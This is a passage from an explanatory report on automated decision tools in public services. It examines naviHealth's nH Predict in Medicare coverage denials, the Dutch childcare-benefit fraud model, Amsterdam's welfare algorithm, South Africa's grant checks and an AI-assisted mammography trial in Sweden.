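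On paper, nH Predict has little authority over when payment stops. The case manager runs it when the patient arrives, tells the family and the facility the expected discharge date, and follows the patient's progress. Near that date, the case manager either asks for more days or recommends that payment stop, and a naviHealth physician decides. The patient can appeal, eventually to a judge. But according to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the projected date.

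In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, received a length-of-stay estimate of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, although she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is stronger evidence that the estimate influenced the denial than the matching dates are. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

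### How an estimate becomes an order

The internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth required case managers to keep their patients' combined days of stay within 3% of the total that nH Predict projected. In 2023 the target was 1%, so if the program projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, those patients could stay 101 days between them.

A target this tight would be hard to meet even if the program were right on average. Suppose it projects ten days for every patient, and real needs average ten days with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of five. For a case manager with 400 patients a year, the program projects 4,000 days in total, and the target allows 4,040. By chance alone, the patients will need more than that in about one year in three. With only ten patients, they will need more than the target allows almost half the time. The case manager then has to miss the target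 or end some stays too early.

The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon returned to hospital. If a patient projected to stay 17 days goes back to hospital on day four, the 13 unused days make it easier for the case manager to meet the target with everyone else.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even if the extra days were justified. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target may not have been the only reason.

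Another case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one recent week. Each patient required records, meetings and conversations with the family. Case managers had to justify any request for more days, so a heavy workload made it easiest to accept the projected date.

If a nurse at the facility said a patient wasn't safe to leave, a NaviHealth training document told staff to reply that the projection came from comparing the patient with similar patients across the country. It suggested they ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" This puts the burden of proof on the nurse, who has seen the patient. NaviHealth said it intended the document to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

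The physicians who made the final decision could have corrected for all this, but staff doubted that they always read the files. In 2021 employees in at least two states complained that naviHealth was ending coverage for patients whom staff had marked as not ready to leave, some of them still on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor conceded that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document.

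In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the physicians had formal authority, but whoever set the target seems to have had much of the real authority. Automation bias explains little of what the case managers describe. They often disagreed with nH Predict and followed it anyway, so training them to be more sceptical would not have helped. Several thought the tool was useful and objected only to how their managers applied it.

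UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth encourages employees to use a tool to deny care. A spokesperson acknowledged the 1% target but said that it used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The last point is a weak defence, because case managers can lower a total only by shortening particular stays. But the documents don't show how many stays the target shortened, and former employees with a grievance may not be typical. Comparing patients' stays before and after naviHealth tightened the target would help to show how much effect it had.

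### Denials at the door

Insurers also decide beforehand whether to pay for a nursing facility stay, a step called prior authorization. Most of the available statistics cover these admission decisions rather than decisions to end payment, which are the main subject of the dispute about nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance company, gave the Senate investigators its own figures on admissions.

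| Share of UnitedHealthcare's prior authorization requests denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Care in facilities after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022, the first full year naviHealth managed them for the company. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that an algorithm caused the rise, because naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations doesn't claim that an algorithm did, and its staff call the data troubling whether the denials came from predictive technology or human discretion.

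The investigators found a January 2022 presentation whose notes describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that the notes are wrong if they mean the program decided admissions. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth used the program to screen admission requests until mid-2023.

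The Senate report also describes UnitedHealthcare's test of a different program, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviewers using it worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes, this was because they found evidence against the requests that the original review had missed. That may be true. A tool that cannot deny requests itself can still increase denials if it points reviewers to reasons for denial.

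### What appeals show about errors

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth claims that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials based on nH Predict. Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) called this figure an error rate in its headline, though the headline also attributed the claim to the lawsuit. The share of appeals that succeed is not the model's error rate, because few patients appeal.

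The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services has published better figures, though they are for admissions rather than length of stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. These insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

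For every 10,000 requests, that makes 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. Nobody re-examined the other 984 denials. If each reversal corrects a mistake, the error rate among all denials depends almost entirely on how many of those 984 were also mistakes.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate among all denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 17% |
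| 13% | 333 | 28% |
| 50% | 697 | 58% |
| 95% | 1,140 | 95% |

Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate is well below 95%. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, so many of the unappealed denials could also be wrong. The 13% in the table is the share of denied requests that insurers should have approved, according to an earlier study by the inspector general that checked a sample of 2019 denials against Medicare's rules. That sample covered all kinds of care, so the figure may not hold for nursing facilities. Sampling denials is still a much better way to measure errors than looking at appeals, because patients don't choose which cases are reviewed.

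A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the hospital may have sent records with the appeal that it left out of the original request. A denial upheld on appeal can also be wrong. nH Predict projected a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, who had a broken leg and whose doctor had told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her care in 2020, a couple of days after the projected date. She lost two appeals, one of them decided by an outside reviewer, before a judge ruled that she was still "a safety risk" and that her care should be paid for in full.

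Appeals also reveal only one kind of error. A patient whom naviHealth wrongly judges ready to leave (a false positive) has a reason to appeal, but nobody appeals when an insurer pays for two weeks of care that a patient didn't need. Even a perfect count of wrongful denials would omit the waste these reviews are supposed to prevent.

NaviHealth's figures in the inspector general's report are worse than average. It processed half of all requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. For UnitedHealth the figure was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A company that reverses almost every appealed denial either reviews the first request badly or gives way whenever anyone objects, and either way patients who don't appeal lose out.

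The pattern is different for more expensive facilities. The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, reports that NaviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals, but that insurers as a whole reversed only 36% of such denials for long-term hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals on appeal. For rehabilitation hospitals, the reversal rate ranged from 14% to 86%. Differences that large may reflect how insurers handle appeals more than how often they make mistakes.

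An insurer could also lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify the denials that patients were likely to appeal. Its stated goal was "making the correct decision early in the process". But if the company took extra care only with patients who were likely to appeal, its reversal rate would fall even though other patients still faced the same errors.

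Patients already in a facility may gain only a few days by winning an appeal. One former case manager told Ross and Herman that after a successful appeal, NaviHealth almost always issued a new denial at the next review. NaviHealth replied that circumstances change, for example when a ramp is installed at the patient's home, and that it sometimes disagrees with the outside reviewer. A patient with an 80% chance of winning each appeal would have only a 41% chance of winning four in a row. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 but lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in the hospital the next day, where he was found to have bacterial meningitis.

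### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of therapy, and his family then spent about $150,000 on his care before he died in July 2023. In November 2023 his estate and another family filed a class action against UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the contract claims continue, but only where UnitedHealth may have broken the terms of its own plan documents (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken*). Those documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The families argue that an algorithm made those decisions instead.

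The surviving claim therefore depends on whether the doctors really made the decisions themselves, regardless of how often the program was wrong. Replacing them with even a perfectly accurate program could break the promise.

UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the eight named plaintiffs. Becker's' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court refused in September 2025, saying that two stages would cause delay and duplicate work. The refusal matters because a single patient's file will probably contain a physician's decision, just as Eric Loomis's file contained a judge's reasons. The influence of a target is much easier to detect in company policy and in thousands of cases.

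On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of records, including its policies for this kind of care since January 2017, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company said it couldn't collect them all in time, and the court moved the deadline from 30 March to 29 April and then extended it again. The records go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, so the public may not learn anything from them until someone files them in court.

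In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised decisions by clinicians (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. On 1 September, a magistrate judge allowed the company to add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

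The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the timetable set in May scheduled it to be ready for trial no earlier than December 2027. Between February and August 2026, the estates of two more named plaintiffs replaced them in the case, according to the caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026).

### Rules that followed

The idea that Medicare patients are entitled to individual decisions is much older than nH Predict. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy and that the government can't let its contractors use unauthorized blanket rules to deny claims.

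In 2023, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule that took effect in January 2024. Insurers must base decisions on the specific individual's circumstances and may not rely on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use a program to predict a length of stay but can't end payment based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first.

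UnitedHealth can argue that it already met this rule, since its physicians issued the denials. The rule covers the grounds for a decision, but not the caseloads and performance reviews that, according to former staff, created pressure. The Senate report therefore recommended that CMS expand its rules to keep predictive technologies from unduly influencing human reviewers.

The admission figures show little sign that the rule reduced denials. Humana denied 6.3% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, five months after the rule took effect, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. In 2026 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley asked the three largest insurers how many patients receive notices that payment will end, how many win their appeals, and how soon the next notice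 arrives. Those answers would be much better evidence about length-of-stay decisions than the admission figures are.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires insurers' software to consider a patient's medical history and individual circumstances and forbids it to rely solely on group data. Only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. It is unclear whether the ban on relying solely on group data covers a program like nH Predict, which uses facts about the individual, but only to find a group of similar people and report how long they stayed.

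A Texas law passed in 2025 bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care. An Arizona law passed the same year requires a medical director to review such denials with independent medical judgment and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Arizona law comes closer to addressing the problem at naviHealth, but it is hard to enforce because a signed form doesn't show whether the physician studied the file or skimmed it. State laws also have limited effect on Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state regulation of them.

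### A federal pilot of AI-assisted review

Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization, but the federal government has begun testing AI tools for it on a limited set of services, as KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, started in six states in January 2026. It covers treatments such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery, but not stays in nursing facilities. Technology companies screen the requests, and a clinician must review any request before the company denies it.

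The government pays these companies a share of the money that their reviews save Medicare, with adjustments for quality. Suppose the share is 15% and a treatment costs $10,000. Denying the request earns the company $1,500 and approving it earns nothing, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. Quality adjustments can offset this incentive only if someone can tell needless treatments from needed ones. No one can do that from the share of requests denied or the share of appeals that patients win. CMS would have to have independent clinicians, who earn nothing from the savings, re-review a random sample of denials and approvals.

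## Fraud-risk selection in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself out of the money it took back from parents. This gave it an incentive like that of the US contractors who earn a share of what they save Medicare. From 2013 it used a predictive model to choose which childcare benefit claims staff should check by hand. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The model selected families partly by nationality, but the rules that ruined them would have been just as harsh if staff had picked the files at random. Many accounts still blame the algorithm for most of the harm.

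### How the model chose claims

Childcare benefit refunds part of the cost of registered day care to about 583,000 households. The refund ranges from a third of the cost for high earners to 96% for the poorest. The authority pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the advance.

Paying before checking also makes the scheme easy to abuse. From 2011, politicians pressed for tougher action on fraud. They pressed harder after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

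The fullest account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published in July 2020. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect past applications. Training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the day care. Each month the model used the scorecard to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1, and staff manually checked the 100 with the highest scores.

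The benefits office also said that it checked, in principle, every claim above 0.8 and then added the next-highest-scoring claims. The two descriptions agree if fewer than 100 claims a month usually scored above 0.8. Low-scoring claims were approved automatically, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's report on the model's part in the scandal. So the model decided low-risk claims by itself but only triggered a further step for the riskiest ones.

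The model predicted errors rather than fraud. The director of the benefits office said the aim was to catch errors before payment so that parents would not face large repayments later, which was sensible given how the scheme worked. But the tax authority's 2016 policy documents describe the same supervision as a way to spot both errors and fraud early, so Amnesty International treats the model as fraud detection.

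### Nationality in the model

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In May 2018 the two answers differed by nine points on the scorecard. The director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but was never enough to make it high by itself.

Documents show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority says it had been in use since 2013. The authority dropped it because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, and concern about discrimination apparently played no part in the decision.

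Nationality is legitimately relevant to these claims because foreigners are entitled to the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the grounds for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. But none of the model's indicators covered whether a foreign applicant had a right to live in the country, so a lawful resident from Ghana and someone with no right to stay got the same points. The data protection authority concluded that the tax authority could have used less intrusive information and that the nationality indicator was discriminatory.

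The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, so it did not penalize people for having dual nationality, contrary to some accounts. However, the tax authority kept data on second nationalities that it should have erased in January 2014, and staff looked up that data in separate fraud investigations.

It also gave the regulator wrong information in July 2017, saying that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. The director conceded in April 2019 that this had been incorrect or incomplete.

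### What the official was told

The tax authority confirmed in writing that the official who received a flagged file did not know why the model had chosen it. The official knew only that the claim was rated among the riskiest of the month, a reason for suspicion that nobody can check.

Suppose the model flags a mother partly because her day care is 30 kilometres from her home. An official who knew this could see that she works next door to the day care and dismiss the concern. Without that reason, the official has to search the whole file for something wrong. In Allegheny County, screeners caught many miscalculated scores because the correct records were on another screen. The Dutch official could read the claim but couldn't compare it with the model's reasons, or notice that the applicant's nationality had contributed to the file's selection and allow for that.

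An unexplained flag can influence a decision without leaving any trace in the file. The file shows that a civil servant examined the documents and found a fault, but not whether they would have overlooked the same fault in an unflagged claim. The tax authority could have measured this by mixing randomly chosen claims with the flagged ones without telling staff which were which. If staff found fault with more of the flagged files, it could then have given a second group the same files with the labels switched, to separate the model's skill from the effect of suspicion.

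### From a flag to a debt

According to the data protection authority, a high score could delay payment while staff asked the parent for documents. If staff approved the claim, the parent received the missing payments along with the next payment. Amnesty International describes a harsher practice in which selection immediately suspended payments. Parents who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong often received no answer.

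The official could label the parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefit because a signature was missing from the day care contract, or because the parent had paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely.

Suppose a poor family's day care costs €12,000 a year. The state refunds 96%, or €11,520, and the parents owe the remaining €480. If they pay only €400, they would lose €77 of the benefit under a proportional rule, which is 96% of the missing €80, but could lose all €11,520 under the authority's rule. A high-earning family that made the same €80 mistake would have to repay about €4,000, because it had received a smaller refund.

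A second rule then made the debt harder to pay. If parents labelled as fraudsters had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically recorded intent or gross negligence, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority used the €3,000 cut-off to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Both families in the example would be over this cut-off, although the size of their debts is not evidence of whether they meant to cheat. Amnesty International describes families who lost their jobs or homes, and others whose marriages broke down.

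### How much of this the model did

The model selected claims, which could delay payment. The statute required parents to repay any overpayment. Reclaiming the whole benefit over a small mistake came from a rigid reading of the statute, a reading that the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted until October 2019. The €3,000 rule and the demand that fraud detection pay for itself were policy choices.

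Staff also selected families without the model, sometimes in discriminatory ways. A team set up in 2013 looked for organized fraud, mostly through day care providers. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authority queried its database for all 6,047 applicants with that nationality and investigated them. Civil servants called one group of families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

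The number of victims is further evidence that the model did not flag most of them. At 100 claims a month, it would have sent staff about 8,400 files between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The gap is large, although some of those parents may not have qualified and the model may have flagged more than 100 claims in some months.

Amnesty International's report calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and doesn't claim that it caused all the harm. Amnesty's announcement of the report, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), is less careful and says that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people "as a result" of the system's design.

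The model still contributed to the harm, because it exposed people to those rules and was more likely to select them if they were foreign. But greater accuracy would not have protected parents who made small mistakes. A parent who forgot a signature had submitted an incorrect application, so flagging her was a true positive by the model's standard, and a more accurate model would have flagged more parents like her.

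Under the threshold rule from the first section, checking the 100 riskiest claims a month is easy to justify if a wrong flag delays a parent by two weeks. But that calculation assumes that staff will simply correct any small error they find in a claim. When a small error can cost a family €11,520, even correct flags often do more harm than good, whatever the threshold.

### Who answered for it

In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. A later advisory committee concluded that the benefits office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them.

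Parliament appointed an inquiry committee in July 2020. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht*, found that the victims had suffered the "unprecedented injustice" of its title. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. It also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

The data protection authority found three breaches of privacy law: keeping data on second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using it to search for organized fraud. It called the last two discriminatory. The junior minister for finance endorsed these conclusions when the report came out, according to a later statement to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that the tax authority faced a fine of €2.75 million after the data protection authority's formal decision in November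 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the fine was formally imposed on the minister of finance because he was responsible for the data. The minister, Wopke Hoekstra, had resigned with the rest of the cabinet but stayed on as caretaker. A fine on a ministry is paid with public money, so its main effect is to put the finding on record.

The resignation and the fine both fell on ministers as office holders. Neither singled out the people who chose the indicators, wrote the €3,000 rule or left parents' questions unanswered. Amnesty International cites an article by journalist Jesse Frederik whose headline says, in translation, that there were tens of thousands of victims but no perpetrators. It also cites a January 2021 press report that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

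This kind of political accountability forced the state to admit the wrong and pay compensation, but it is a poor way to find out which decision caused which harm. When a cabinet resigns over the whole affair, it remains unclear whether the model, the recovery rules or the behaviour of staff was the worst problem, and a successor could fix the wrong one.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward. Complicated procedures and changing political demands slowed the remaining payments, and some parents faced years of waiting. Amnesty International objects that a fixed sum provides no specific redress for discrimination. Such redress is hard to provide when neither the parent nor the official learned why the model had selected the parent's file.

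NL Times reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department spent about five years on Smart Check, a model meant to avoid these mistakes when selecting social assistance applications for closer review. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on code and documents that the city handed over as soon as the journalists asked. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

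The safeguards for Amsterdam's model dealt with much of what had gone wrong at the tax authority. The model used 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender, ethnic background or other legally protected traits, and it was of a type whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted a council of citizens about the design (Openresearch.amsterdam, *Slimme Check*, 2024). According to the Municipality of Amsterdam, an employee checked every application that the model flagged as worth investigating. A flag did not lead to automatic rejection, but investigators could ask applicants for bank statements, summon them or visit their homes.

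The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the first version.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
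| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalize the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, though someone who cares most that a flag means the same for everyone would equalize the measure in the third row.

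Removing nationality from the features had not been enough, because other features can be correlated with it. So the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among past cases not worth investigating. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of each group's flags that were wrong grew. The model also became less fair to full-time parents.

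The city then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023 (its own register gives April to July). The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations mostly increased, but the chance of finding a real problem was about the same as under the old process. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

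Investigations probably rose because a threshold suited to the training cases flagged far too many people in the pilot. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and a three-month pilot may be too short to tell a lasting pattern from chance.

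The model also completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same months for comparison. Randomly assigning half of the applications to each method would have fixed this. The journalists' analysis also has weaknesses, because privacy law forced them to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

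Still, Amsterdam found the faults within months, whereas the tax authority used its nationality indicator for years. The city had decided in advance to judge the pilot by whether it was better for residents, and it ended the pilot when the results were bad. Other agencies often didn't check for such faults. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

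### South Africa's automated grant checks

Dutch officials opened the files that the system flagged, whereas in South Africa automated checks largely determined whether some of the country's poorest people got a monthly payment, and they couldn't use the appeal to explain why a check was wrong.

The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with too little to live on. It now pays R370 a month, or about $23. The system checks applicants against government databases on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and looks at how much money enters their bank accounts, but it doesn't forecast anything. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out that a bank deposit isn't necessarily income, since it may be a loan or someone else's money.

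Suppose a woman with no income borrows R400 from a neighbour and receives R300 from her sister for food. Her account shows R700, which is above the R624 monthly limit, so the check counts her as having enough. She loses the grant even though she received the money because she had no income.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) describes how the rules removed ways to correct this. From August 2021, people had to appeal electronically and could not submit new evidence. From April 2022, they could apply only online, and the bank check prevailed whenever it conflicted with the databases. The woman in the example could appeal but couldn't show that R400 was a loan.

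Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so approvals fell mainly because fewer people applied under the new rules. This fits the judge's conclusion that the online form kept people away, but it doesn't show that the checks were accurate in either month.

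The two organizations that sued the government say that the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If these figures are right and apply to people who appeal, then the databases wrongly excluded 330 of every 1,000 appellants, and at most ten of them won their appeals. As with the US insurers, the outcomes of appeals don't give an error rate, because an appeal that examines only the original information will usually reach the original result, whether or not it was right.

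Fasken's *Breaking Barriers* (2025), published by the law firm, reports that the High Court in Pretoria struck down six of the grant's regulations on 23 January 2025, including the database checks and the ban on new evidence in appeals. The court also ruled against the bank checks and online-only applications. The government's lawyers had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow.

The court found the system inaccurate, and Twala also held that the online application had the "ulterior purpose" of limiting how many people received the grant. According to a passage quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), the agencies had stayed within budget through "procedural barriers". On this view, the wrongful refusals were useful to the state, so it had little reason to look for them. The Dutch demand that fraud detection pay for itself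 created a similar problem.

The government says its checks keep out people who don't qualify, and the Treasury argues the country can't afford to comply with the ruling. Bizcommunity's *State is blocking access to Sassa grants, argue activists* reports that the social development department also argues that complaints posted on X show applicants can get online. That is weak evidence, because people without internet access can't post complaints there. The campaigners estimate that about 14% of those eligible have no internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

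Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard it on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa's R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*. About nine million people are currently approved for the grant, which the government has extended until 31 March 2027.

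## Breast cancer screening with AI triage

Researchers in Sweden tested an AI system for breast cancer screening on about 53,000 women, compared them with as many women screened in the usual way, and followed both groups for two years. By contrast, Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare model lasted three months and had no comparison group. The Swedish system's authority was limited to setting how many radiologists would look at a woman's images, and a radiologist still decided whether she needed more tests.

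### Two radiologists for every image

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually check each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) separately, which is called double reading. If they disagree, a meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading finds 6% to 15% more cancers than single reading, according to ScienceBlog's *AI performs comparably to human readers of mammograms*.

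Double reading takes up a lot of specialists' time, almost all of it spent on healthy women. In Sweden, it finds cancer in about five of every 1,000 women screened. It also misses some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme, where screening found only about 70% of cancers. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so programmes would like to know which images need a second reader.

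### What the software decided

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) let software triage mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Only 172 women opted out.

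In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.

| Score | Share of women | Who read the images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 92.1% | One radiologist |
| 10 | 7.2% | Two radiologists |
| No score | 0.7% | Two radiologists |

The program labelled the riskiest 1.2% of images as extra high risk. The researchers told radiologists to recall women whose images had this label unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

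For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to read the images before switching on the marks, much as call screeners in Allegheny County assess a report before running their tool. But radiologists could see the score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to influence them and called this a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring images should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms there, and seeing a 10 should make them look harder.

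Going without a second reading can harm a woman if the only reader misses her cancer. The software's most important power was therefore to withhold that reading, which it did for 92% of women.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the AI labelled extra high risk. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

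The first results came out in August 2023 and covered about 80,000 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, according to The Independent's *AI may be able to safely assess breast cancer scans*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The results were enough to show that detection hadn't dropped. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said they were "not enough on their own" to justify using the system in screening programmes.

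Hernström and colleagues then reported on all the women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and this time the difference in cancers was statistically significant. False positives hardly changed, so the radiologists seem to have become better at telling which women had cancer. If they had just become quicker to recall women, false positives would have risen too.

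The advantage may have grown during the trial. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 26,000 or so women, a much larger gap than in the interim results. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system and perhaps came to trust it more, but chance could also explain the change. Greater trust would also make radiologists more likely to follow the system when it is wrong.

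### Cancers between screenings

The number of cancers found at screening leaves out the cancers that everyone missed. It can also make overdiagnosis look like success. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused the woman trouble, so she gets treatment she didn't need.

For these reasons the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some grew quickly after the screening, and nobody could have seen them in time. But random assignment should give both groups about the same number of those, so the group screened with a method that misses more of the dangerous cancers should have more interval cancers.

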